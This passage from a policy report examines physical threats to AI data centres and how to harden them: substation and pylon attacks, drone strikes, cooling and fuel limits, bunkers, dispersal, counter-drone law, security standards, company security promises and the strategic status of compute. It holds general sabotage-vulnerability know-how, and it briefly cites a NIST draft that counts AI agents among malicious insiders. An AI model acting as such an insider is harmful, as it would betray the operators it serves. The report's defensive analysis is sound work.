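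Yandex arranged for other cloud companies to take in its customers' data and services. It also added drone attacks to the events for which its user agreement excludes liability. Customers may not get much from insurers either. Abuwasel notes that ordinary property and business interruption policies often exclude acts of war.

### Power, cooling and fibre beyond the fence

A saboteur can shut down a data centre without a military drone by attacking its power supply. High-voltage lines cross open country for many kilometres, and utilities own some of the substations that feed a campus and may protect them with little more than a fence and a camera.

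The best-known attack on a substation happened at Metcalf, near San Jose, California, in April 2013. Gunfire damaged 17 transformers, and repairs took 27 days. Somebody also cut nearby telephone and fibre cables. Grid operators prevented a regional outage by rerouting electricity, but they couldn't do that for a data centre that drew all its power from the damaged substation.

| Attack | What it damaged | What followed |
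|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | 17 transformers | No widespread blackout; 27 days of repairs |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Two substations | About 45,000 customers without power, some for four days |
| Grünheide, near Berlin, March 2024 | A pylon | Tesla's car factory stopped for about a week |
| South-east Berlin, September 2025 | Two pylons | About 50,000 customers without power, some for 60 hours |
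| South-west Berlin, January 2026 | High-voltage cables | About 45,000 households and 2,000 businesses without power, some for more than four days |

The attacks in Germany were arson, and left-wing extremists claimed responsibility for them in published letters. They named a nearby technology park as the target of the September 2025 attack, and in the letter about the January 2026 attack they complained about the energy that AI consumes. Most of the people who lost power had no connection to the park or to AI. In Moore County, an 87-year-old woman who relied on an oxygen machine died, and the medical examiner ruled her death a homicide.

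Most large data centres have generators, but not always enough fuel for a long outage. A site with two days of fuel would have needed deliveries during the longest outages in Moore County and in both Berlin blackouts, on roads where the traffic lights were out. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 20-megawatt data centre would use about 130,000 litres a day, or four or five tanker loads. A campus drawing 2,000 megawatts would use 13 million litres a day, more than 430 tanker loads, which no supplier could deliver at short notice. The owner would have to shut down most of the chips and keep the generators for the cooling pumps, the security systems and the machines that hold the saved checkpoints.

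Stopping a training run for a few days is expensive but doesn't destroy anything if the engineers have a recent checkpoint. Losing the cooling while the chips are running is more dangerous. A rack that gives off 100 kilowatts heats 200 litres of water by 10 degrees Celsius in about 84 seconds, so the chips must slow down or switch off almost immediately, which they normally do automatically. A saboteur who reached the pumps could cause a long outage fairly easily but would find it harder to ruin the chips.

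Fibre cuts do the least harm to training, because a run uses the cluster's internal network and can continue for hours or days with no outside connection. A site that answers customers' requests can't do so once its last cable is cut. In July 2024, during the Paris Olympics, saboteurs damaged long-distance fibre cables in several parts of France. Operators could reroute traffic, so the damage mostly just slowed or interrupted service in some areas. A new rural campus may have only two cable routes, and these sometimes share a bridge or a stretch of trench.

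### Plots against data centres

The clearest known plot against an American data centre failed at an early stage. In 2021 Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up an AWS site in Ashburn, Virginia, hoping to disable about 70 percent of the internet. Someone who saw his posts on an online forum reported him to the FBI. Agents arrested him after an undercover employee gave him fake explosives, and he was sentenced to ten years in prison.

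Pendley badly overestimated what he could achieve, because traffic would have moved to other buildings. The main harm would have been to the people inside the data centre. Nothing at the site stopped him. The case depended on a member of the public who took a threat seriously, so an operator choosing between another camera and a good working relationship with the police may benefit more from the relationship.

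Domestic plots have also involved drones. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Tennessee accused of planning to fly an explosive drone into a Nashville substation. Undercover agents were again involved from early on, and the device could not have exploded.

Attacks have also targeted people involved in decisions about data centres. In April 2026, somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre project. The shooter left a note opposing data centres.

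Residents who oppose a new campus usually object to its noise, its water use or its effect on electricity bills. They attend hearings, file lawsuits and march, all of which the law protects. Some protesters block a gate, which may be an offence but doesn't threaten anyone's life. Security staff who put all these people on one watch list would waste their time and probably make neighbours less willing to report a real threat. A stated intention to hurt people or destroy equipment is a better reason to investigate someone than opposition to the project.

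### What hardening can achieve

#### Power and cooling

Spare transformers are probably the best-value defence against sabotage. A new large transformer often takes two to four years to arrive, while installing a spare kept nearby takes weeks. At an assumed $10 million, a spare would add about 0.04 percent to the cost, excluding chips, of Meta's Hyperion campus. It should be kept well away from the transformers it would replace, because fire can spread between them. Walls around the transformers and a second power line from a different direction also help.

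Some AI campuses generate their own electricity from gas. They then don't depend on distant power lines and substations, but they do depend on a pipeline and on turbines that are also hard to replace. Guards can watch an on-site power station more easily than distant equipment, but it is still a weak point if the site has no other supply. On-site power is therefore most useful as an addition to the grid.

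If T-Invariant is right about the soot, a sealed cooling system would have saved many of Yandex's servers. Such a system recirculates air or liquid inside the hall and passes the heat outside through a metal surface, so smoke stays out. This takes more energy than blowing in cold air. A cheaper compromise is to keep outside-air cooling but fit dampers that close when a sensor detects smoke, and to shut down the servers until the air clears. Sealing doesn't protect the fans and chillers outside. Many new sites will get part of this protection even if their operators haven't planned for an attack, because the newest AI racks need liquid cooling.

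Dividing a building into compartments could limit the kind of water damage that AWS's sites suffered. Fire-resistant walls and separate drains can keep a fire in one hall, and the water used to fight it, from reaching the next. Yandex lost "several modules" at Kaluga and kept the others, at least at first. The modular design may be part of the reason, but Yandex hasn't said why the rest survived.

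#### Stopping drones

Security analysts interviewed in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) list jammers and nets as the cheaper defences against drones, and interceptor missiles and underground construction as the expensive ones. Jammers don't work against every drone, and they can disrupt other people's radios. Nets suit a row of transformers better than a roof of several hectares, and they won't stop a missile.

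Interceptors can shoot down most of what an attacker sends and still fail to protect a building. If each drone has a 90 percent chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. Even if the defence stops 99 percent of drones, the figure is 18 percent. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war. A data centre owner who relies on air defence should therefore assume that something will eventually get through, and plan the compartments and spare parts accordingly.

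Hiding a data centre's location seems unlikely to protect it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "big, sprawling industrial structures" that appear on Google Maps. A campus with its own substation and hundreds of cooling units is easy to recognise from above. Even so, Watters said Oracle was reluctant to reveal where all its Gulf data centres are, and Yandex's own map service blurs its cloud sites, including Sasovo and Kaluga. It isn't known when the blurring began, so these sites can't show that blurring failed.

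#### Bunkers

Concrete walls can protect equipment from fragments and a nearby blast at moderate cost. Surviving a direct hit takes a much thicker roof or an underground site. Such bunkers reportedly cost more than $2,000 per square foot. If a one-gigawatt training cluster needed a million square feet, the bunker would cost about $2 billion. The Wall Street Journal puts the servers and infrastructure for a gigawatt at $50 billion or more, so the bunker would add around 4 percent to the cost.

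A bunker protects only what is inside it. A gigawatt of electricity has to come in and the same amount of heat has to get out, through equipment in contact with outside air or water. An attacker could stop the cluster by hitting the cooling units on the surface, though the owner would still have the chips and could start again after repairing the cooling. The price of a bunker sounds affordable, but underground construction can take longer, and the delay may put off AI companies more than the price.

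Bunkers therefore make more sense for a small store of checkpoints and encryption keys than for a whole campus. They also make sense where attacks are frequent, as in Ukraine. UAE officials have raised the idea of underground data centres, and the Gulf AI companies G42 and Humain have announced plans to harden their infrastructure but have given no details. Winter-Levy, who already opposed building American AI data centres in the region before the war, told EnterpriseAM that such measures are expensive and make the economics of building there "much more challenging".

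### Why dispersal helps storage more than training

Keeping a copy at another site is the cheapest way to protect data. In February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that government data could move to cloud services abroad. A Russian cruise missile hit a government data centre early in the war, but by then Ukraine had begun moving its records out of the country. By contrast, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files because the storage system had no backup elsewhere.

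An AI company can also protect a model's checkpoints by copying them to another site. Ten terabytes takes about 13 minutes to send over a link of 100 billion bits per second, and the storage costs very little compared with the training run. Encrypting each copy and keeping the key somewhere else would help guard against theft. A company that copies its checkpoints every day would lose at most a day of training progress in a strike, though it would still lose the chips.

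Chips can't be copied, so dispersing them works differently. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and each site has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed during a war, independently of the others.

| | One site of 100,000 chips | Five sites of 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of chips lost | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of losing every chip | 10% | 0.001% |
| Chance of losing at least one site | 10% | 41% |
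| Chance of losing data copied to every site | 10% | 0.001% |

Dispersal makes it far less likely that the company loses everything, but doesn't reduce the average loss. It also makes some loss much more likely. For stored data this hardly matters, because any surviving site has a complete copy. A training run that uses all five sites at once stops whenever one fails, and can resume only after engineers have redistributed the work among the remaining chips. It then runs about 20 percent slower.

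Splitting the run also slows training even when nobody attacks, because the whole cluster waits for the slowest link each time its chips exchange updates. Long-distance links with enough capacity are expensive and give saboteurs more cable to cut. The draft SL5 standard would also ban such links. Dispersal would be more attractive if training methods that exchange updates less often turn out to work as well for the largest models.

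Running AI models is much easier to spread across sites than training them. Each copy of a finished model needs only a few racks, so a company can answer requests from dozens of sites and redirect them when one site goes down. The work of Gulf data centres that mainly serve local businesses could be divided among more sites with little loss of performance.

The UAE is considering splitting up the country's largest project, a planned five-gigawatt AI campus that G42 is leading in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that the government might replace the 26-square-kilometre site with a network of data centres across the country, according to EnterpriseAM. The first gigawatt, already under construction, wouldn't be affected. Smaller sites would limit what one missile could destroy, but they would all still be within range of Iran, as Amazon's three zones were. Each would also need its own substation,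 guards and air defence. A second site in another country would protect better against a war, but it would give the UAE less of the local computing power it wants.

### Who may stop a drone in the United States

The owner of an American data centre who sees a suspicious drone overhead may watch it, report it and send staff indoors, but generally may not bring it down. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting at one can be the same crime as shooting at an aeroplane. Jamming its radio link breaks communications law. For detection, radar and cameras usually carry less legal risk than devices that read the signals between a drone and its pilot, which may count as wiretaps.

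For years, only the US departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security had clear authority to disable drones. They could use it only for particular purposes, such as guarding military bases, nuclear sites or major public events. A private data centre would rarely have qualified for this protection.

The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, extended counter-drone authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies. Their officers must first complete federal training and certification, and may use only approved equipment against drones that pose a credible threat. The law doesn't give this authority to private companies or their guards.

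A data centre can therefore now get protection from a trained local force, but only if the officers are already on site. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in two minutes. Few police forces could reach a rural campus in that time, and most would have little reason to station a counter-drone team there permanently, though they might do so for a few days after a specific threat.

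The proposed Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act would go further in protecting critical sites from drones, but it is still a bill and gives owners no powers today. Such powers should be granted carefully, because most drones near a data centre belong to hobbyists, surveyors or journalists, a downed drone can injure someone as it falls, and jamming could affect aircraft or emergency radios nearby. But if only a distant police officer may act, a site effectively has no defence against a fast attack. A reasonable compromise would be to let trained guards at a few of the most important sites use approved equipment under federal supervision, with every use reported and reviewed.

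Until the law changes, American owners have to concentrate on limiting the damage from a drone attack. A detection system can give them a minute or two to close the air dampers, move people away from the outer walls and start the generators. It can't protect the transformers, so owners still need spares.

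## Standards, laws and company commitments on physical protection

Few laws specify how well owners must protect a data centre, though laws on drones and biometric data limit the methods they may use. Most owners use general security standards that predate large AI clusters. AI companies have also made voluntary commitments, some of which refer to RAND's five security levels.

### RAND's physical measures, level by level

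RAND's 2024 benchmarks list the measures experts would expect at each security level. SL2 includes office security and careful disposal of printed papers. Each level includes everything from the levels below it, and the measures become much stricter from SL3.

| Level | Main physical measures | General standard RAND attaches to the level | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Keep data centres guarded or locked at all times; sweep them frequently for intruders and routinely for unauthorised devices | NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent | 2 |
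| SL4 | Add guards and digital surveillance; log all access; allow no devices near the equipment that holds the weights | FedRAMP High, for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data | 4 |
| SL5 | Add many more guards; supervise everyone who enters; inspect devices rigorously and routinely; disable most communication in the hardware | Protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence | 8 |

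These benchmarks leave the operator a lot of discretion. A locked building with nobody on duty would satisfy "guarded or locked", and the list sets no minimum time for barriers to delay an intruder or maximum time for guards to respond. A site could therefore meet the SL3 wording even if its responders would arrive too late. Penetration tests of the building, which RAND also expects starting at SL3, should expose that problem if the testers time the response.

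RAND advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, unless they need to move up several levels within a few years. Those companies should start early on whatever takes longest, which for physical protection is usually construction.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. It also doubted that anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. RAND's 2026 design for a secure inference data centre is consistent with this because it gives up ordinary connectivity.

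Nevo has proposed a national programme to reach SL5 that includes facility security. RAND has also defined five separate levels for protecting algorithmic insights, and it presented an SL3 standard at a workshop in July 2026, according to NIST's agenda (2026). A detailed SL3 standard could be more useful to most companies than another SL5 design, because SL3 is much closer to what they can afford.

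### What the general standards require

#### NIST SP 800-53

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for US federal systems, and one chapter covers physical and environmental protection. That chapter's controls require operators to keep a list of who may enter, check people at the doors, monitor for intrusions, record deliveries and prepare for fires, floods and power cuts. NIST also publishes three baseline sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

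Many controls contain blanks for the operator to fill in. One requires security portals at "organization-defined locations", so an operator could choose a single door. The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, specifies every entrance and exit of the Red Zone, where the sensitive machines are. Another control restricts who may enter without an escort. The draft limits unescorted entry to people with the highest of five internal clearances and requires a second authorised person to be present.

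NIST leaves both controls, and the one on emanations, out of its high-impact baseline, so a site can meet that baseline without portals or radio shielding.

Assessors check compliance by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing equipment. Cloud companies that sell to US agencies usually need an independent assessment under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. The catalogue also has an optional control under which testers try to get past the barriers at a building's entrances, with or without warning. The high-impact baseline omits this control too, so an operator can pass without such a test.

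SP 800-171, the standard RAND links to SL3, is a shorter list of requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. The version in current defence contracts has 110, six of them on physical protection. A company that met all six would have controlled doors, escorted visitors and entry logs, but might have no fence or night guard.

#### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

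ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, 14 of them physical, including secure perimeters, entry controls, surveillance, protected cabling and safe disposal of equipment. A company may leave out a control if it explains why. A certification body audits the company in two stages, returns every year for a smaller check and repeats the full audit every three years.

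The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A customer should therefore check that the scope lists the data centre's address, because a certificate for the head office alone is not evidence of security at other sites.

Under SOC 2, an American accounting standard, an independent accountant reports on whether a company's controls meet a set of criteria, which include restricting physical access to data centres and making data unreadable before discarding equipment. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, so it is much better evidence that guards check badges in practice.

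An AI company that rents its data centre can leave the landlord's controls out of its SOC 2 report and refer readers to the landlord's report. This is reasonable, since the landlord employs the guards, but a customer who reads only the AI company's report may learn almost nothing about the building's security. Landlords usually share their reports only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

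ISO and SOC 2 audits are good at catching neglect, such as a former employee's badge that still works or a camera that has been broken for months. They are much weaker evidence that a site could stop a capable attacker, because neither requires the operator to specify what kind of attacker it plans for or to show that responders would arrive in time.

### The gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation

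In February 2026 FAI compared widely used standards, including all of those above, with the needs of a data centre that has one owner and one tenant and trains frontier models. It found that the standards were not designed for AI training, though it considers many of their controls essential for any data centre.

Most of the gaps concern networks and hardware. For example, ordinary monitoring tools may be too slow for the traffic inside a cluster. A few suppliers dominate the AI hardware market, so buyers have little power to demand better security. Shutting down a cluster to contain an attack wastes expensive computing time, which may tempt an operator to wait too long.

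The gap in physical standards appears when an operator has to plan for attacks by states. FAI argues that buildings, power and cooling then need more attention, as do emanations. Companies can either treat an AI cluster like any other data centre or write their own rules. If each company writes its own, customers and governments can't easily compare them.

FAI recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and adding an overlay, a document that adapts existing controls to a particular use. This is quicker than writing a new standard because assessors already know the controls. However, the overlay's writers would have to fill in the blanks in SP 800-53 with figures, such as a maximum response time. IAPS, which also found that no standard existed specifically for AI data centres, prefers to build a new standard in phases, beginning with current best practice.

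### New guidance for AI data centres

NIST published its first draft on the subject, SP 800-239, in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and lists threats such as stolen models, tampered firmware and malicious insiders, among which it counts AI agents. It acknowledges that established standards for AI data centres don't yet exist.

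Following the draft would improve an operator's software security, but it has almost nothing on buildings or guards. Guo and Tomlinson exclude the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, leaving them to a related initiative. They mention that an attack on power or cooling could stop the computers, but don't recommend how to prevent one.

NIST accepted comments on the draft by Guo and Tomlinson until 25 September 2026. In late August, its publication page listed only that draft, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early October.

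Work on physical security standards is at an earlier stage. *Securing AI Data Center* describes NIST's July workshop on AI data centre security, which included a session on construction, power, and physical and personnel security. A speaker also presented "AI705", an adaptation for AI data centres of the rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The workshop shows that NIST is working on these subjects, but its talks set no requirements for operators.

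The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) are meant as a foundation for more detailed best practices on physical security. The association represents companies that make and sell security products, so buyers have reason to check whether its eventual advice favours equipment over cheaper measures. The European standards body ETSI has published requirements for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), these include access control, secure start-up and the isolation of customers who share a chip.

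The draft SL5 standard is the only one of these documents with detailed rules for an AI site's walls, doors and escorts, and it is voluntary. Thiergart and colleagues present version 0.1 as a partial overlay on SP 800-53, limited to measures that take years to prepare. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing but say the contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

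### What the law requires

#### United States

No US federal law sets a minimum level of physical protection for commercial AI data centres. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for defence and intelligence agencies and NIST to work with industry to write new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The plan includes this in a section on military and intelligence use and puts no duty on private owners. That same month, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had attached security conditions to AI data centres on federal land.

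Guidance can still become binding through government contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP now require contractors to follow SP 800-53, and that a final SP 800-239 might become binding in the same way. Even then, the contracts would gain no new requirements for fences or guards unless NIST's related initiative produced its own guidance.

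In the defence act of December 2025, Congress told the Department of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, and to write the requirements into its contracts. The framework covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host the technology, so it could apply to data centre owners as well as AI companies. Congress also directed the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. AI companies that don't sell to the military don't have to follow either the framework or the guidance.

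A separate federal standard, approved after the Metcalf shooting, covers the physical security of electrical substations. It requires grid owners to assess their most important substations, to have another organisation check the assessment, and to prepare a protection plan. It applies only where losing the substation could destabilise the wider grid, so it may not cover a substation that serves one campus, even though the campus can't run without it.

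Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights. The law refers to "cybersecurity practices" and doesn't mention guards or barriers, so a company could comply by describing only its software protections. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, which includes breaking a voluntary promise made in its published framework.

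#### United Kingdom

The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation created no new legal duties, but it gives operators more government support, including threat information from the security agencies and coordination with the emergency services during an incident.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the UK government introduced it in November 2025, covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents, giving initial notice within 24 hours. Fines could reach £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill concerns the security of network and information systems, so a break-in or a damaged transformer would matter to the regulator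 mainly through its effect on those systems.

#### European Union

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires member states to identify critical entities, and requires those entities to assess their risks and protect their premises. It covers data centre services, but exempts digital infrastructure, the sector that includes them, from most of its duties, including physical protection, because another directive, NIS2, already covers that sector. Member states may set stricter national rules.

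NIS2 requires operators to protect both their computers and the computers' physical surroundings. Detailed rules from 2024 require data centre and cloud companies to protect their utilities, defend against physical threats and control access at the perimeter. But NIS2's definition of a data centre service excludes sites that a company runs only for its own use. An AI company that trained models only for itself in its own building might therefore fall outside the data centre rules. The UK bill would cover the same building if it used 10 megawatts.

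Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they meet the duty by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, companies should define the attackers they protect against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They should also admit only the staff who need to be in a data centre and regularly inspect the site for unauthorised people and devices. These measures closely resemble those in RAND's SL3. Companies can use other methods that achieve the same aim. The Commission can demand documents and access to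 a model, but the Act doesn't set up routine inspections of data centres.

### What the AI companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. These include a promise to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to keep unreleased model weights safe. Each company has also published its own framework and revises it often, so the table lists the version described.

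| Company and document | Main security promise | Physical protection of data centres | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | A public roadmap of security goals, with regular reports on risk | No measurable rules | Outside reviewers for some risk reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Layered defences and restricted access for models with dangerous abilities | No measurable rules | Regular third-party security audits |
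| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Recommended RAND levels, rising from SL2 to SL4 as models gain dangerous abilities | Only through the RAND levels | None named for the level reached |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Restricted access to high-risk models and protection against hacking and theft | Not specified | None named for security |
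| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Security sufficient to stop theft by a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | Not specified | None named for this claim |

Google DeepMind's approach is the easiest to translate into physical measures, because a promise to reach SL3 implies guards or locks, sweeps and penetration tests. But the company presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't publish evidence of which level its own sites have reached. xAI usefully names the attacker it claims to stop, but outsiders can't judge the claim without a test result. Meta promises to protect the most dangerous models against theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

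Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy made certain security standards a condition for developing or releasing more capable models. Version 3 of the policy treats many of its later goals as targets on which the company will report progress. This is probably more honest about what one company can do to defend against a state, but it is a weaker promise because Anthropic could miss a target and still continue its work.

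Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on data centres that other companies run. A promise by Anthropic doesn't bind its landlord's guards unless the lease includes it, and leases are private. Google, Meta and xAI run large sites of their own, so they could tighten physical security without renegotiating a contract.

The outside checks in the table may not include a visit to a data centre. An auditor could test OpenAI's software to confirm that the company restricts access to weights, and a reviewer could read an Anthropic risk report without visiting a site. The companies' SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates have the limits described earlier. They may also cover only the product sold to business customers, and not the research systems that hold the most valuable weights.

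The EU code is therefore the clearest commitment on physical protection that most of these companies have made. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but Article 55 still applies to any Meta model capable enough to be covered, so the company must show by other means that it protects those models.

### Should governments require physical protection?

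The main argument for binding rules is that a theft can harm people who have no say in a company's security budget. In an invented example, a response team costs $20 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a theft from 4 percent to 2 percent. A theft would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $10 billion. The team saves the company an average of $10 million a year, which is less than the team costs. The average saving rises to $210 million a year when the public's losses are included. A company in that position would underinvest even if it understood the risk perfectly, and a competitor that spent less would have an advantage.

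*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that regulators and industry groups had set up these regimes because they believed market forces weren't enough. A regime worked less well if it lacked a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance or a means of enforcement.

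By that test, the present arrangements for AI data centres are all incomplete. The EU has a requirement, a regulator and fines, but no regular checks of the sites. The American defence act provides for requirements that would apply only to suppliers. The companies' frameworks contain some requirements and a little verification, but there is hardly any enforcement outside California.

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to do better.

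| Approach | Who would have to comply | Likely level of security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

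These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on other industries and on interviews. Nobody has tried any of the four on AI companies at full scale. The ratings concern AI developers' security in general. For buildings, a regulator would have to decide whom to hold responsible, probably both the developer and the data centre's owner.

Critics of mandatory rules worry that fixed checklists go out of date, and recent experience supports them. In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step for protecting weights, and RAND made it part of SL4. A year later, researchers recovered secret keys from the server processors that confidential computing relies on. A law based on RAND's 2024 list would have required an expensive measure with a known weakness, and companies might have treated compliance as proof that they were safe.

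Physical measures usually age more slowly. Locked doors, escorts and response times mattered to nuclear engineers in the 1970s and still do. Drones are an exception, because a rule written around fences would not have covered them. A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying the result a site must achieve and letting the owner choose the measures. The US programme for chemical plants did this until Congress let it lapse in 2023. It set 18 performance standards, such as deterring, detecting and delaying an attack, and each plant proposed its own measures to meet them. Inspectors need more skill to judge these proposals than to count cameras, and owners are less certain what will pass.

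The other main objection is that rules favour large companies. A response team that the owner of a campus like Hyperion could easily afford might ruin a start-up. Mitch and colleagues recommend scaling the requirements to a company's risk and resources. For physical security, it would be better to scale them to what the building holds, because a thief gains just as much from stealing a dangerous model if its developer is small. A start-up that rents space in a well-guarded data centre could meet most of the requirements through its landlord and share the cost with other tenants.

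The case for mandatory rules is strongest for the few sites that hold the weights of the most capable models. A rule for them could specify the kind of attacker that the site must stop, set how quickly responders must arrive and require an independent team to test both. The operator could choose its own fences and locks. Governments would first need enough inspectors who understand both guard forces and AI clusters and can keep a site's weak points secret.

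## Why governments treat compute clusters as strategic assets

Governments care how well companies guard their AI sites partly because a theft could harm outsiders. Many officials also see compute, the processing power that AI chips supply, as a source of national strength. They worry about losing it in a war and about rivals gaining more of it.

### The case for the strategic label

Governments treat compute clusters as strategic assets partly because training the best AI models takes so much computation. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. He thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, and that a training run of that size would need about 5 gigawatts of power. If more computation keeps producing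 better models, a country with few chips will struggle to train a leading one, however good its researchers are.

A few companies own most of this compute, and they keep it in large, conspicuous buildings. Belfield expected that regulators could oversee frontier AI by watching the 5 to 10 biggest companies. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 percent. A handful of campuses the size of Meta's Hyperion could hold a large share of a country's capacity.

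The chips are also hard to replace. Belfield points out that many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of restricted nuclear technology has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists the export-controlled chips as one reason American data centres are attractive to foreign adversaries.

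Armed forces also now use the models, often on the same commercial clouds as banks and shops. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites news reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during its strikes on Iran. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (WiredGov, 2026) notes that AWS also hosts the US military's Maven Smart System, and that Ukraine runs its battlefield management system, Delta, in the public cloud.

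If all of this is right, an attacker who destroyed a few sites could set back both a country's economy and its armed forces, and no company can defend itself against a missile. Governments have started to act on this argument, but they have done more to build clusters than to guard them. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act in April 2026, one on grid infrastructure and one on large-scale energy infrastructure. The act lets a president use federal money to expand industries that national defence needs.

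### Where the case is weak

Once a model is trained, anyone with a copy of its weights can run it on a few racks in another country, so destroying the training site doesn't take the model away from its owner. This strengthens the case for guarding the weights but weakens the case for defending every building. Large clusters still matter for training the next model and for running thousands of copies of the current one at once.

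Chips also lose value quickly, unlike a port or an oil field. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30 percent a year, a five-year-old chip provides about 27 percent as much per dollar of its original price as a new one. A government planning decades ahead should therefore care more about chip factories, power lines and trained engineers than about any one cluster. But old chips are still valuable to a country that can't buy new ones, as Yandex's difficulty in replacing its machines shows.

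A lead in AI may not last long either. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that openly released models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. DeepSeek's January 2025 model, which needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals, had surprised senior US officials. If an adversary can download a model almost as good within months, destroying or protecting one training cluster changes little. The usual reply is that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI does most AI research by itself. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but the deterrence theories described below rely heavily on the argument.

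Developers can benefit from describing an ordinary cloud campus as vital to the nation, because the label may help them get quick permits, cheap power or a way around local objections to noise and water use. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and a project can qualify by protecting national security. One way to test such a claim is to ask whether the owner will accept duties in return, such as response times that outsiders can check. The British designation of data centres as critical infrastructure fails this test because it brought support without new duties.

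The label "strategic asset" therefore fits only a few data centres well, mainly those that train the most capable models or do important military work.

### When a data centre becomes a military target

Strategic importance doesn't by itself make a building a lawful target. The law of armed conflict sets rules for how each side may fight, whether or not it had the right to go to war. In March 2026, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applied those rules to the strikes on AWS in the UAE and Bahrain. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the main targeting rules, but customary law binds them to much the same rules.

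The law treats every object as either civilian or a military objective. To count as a military objective, a data centre must meet two conditions:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

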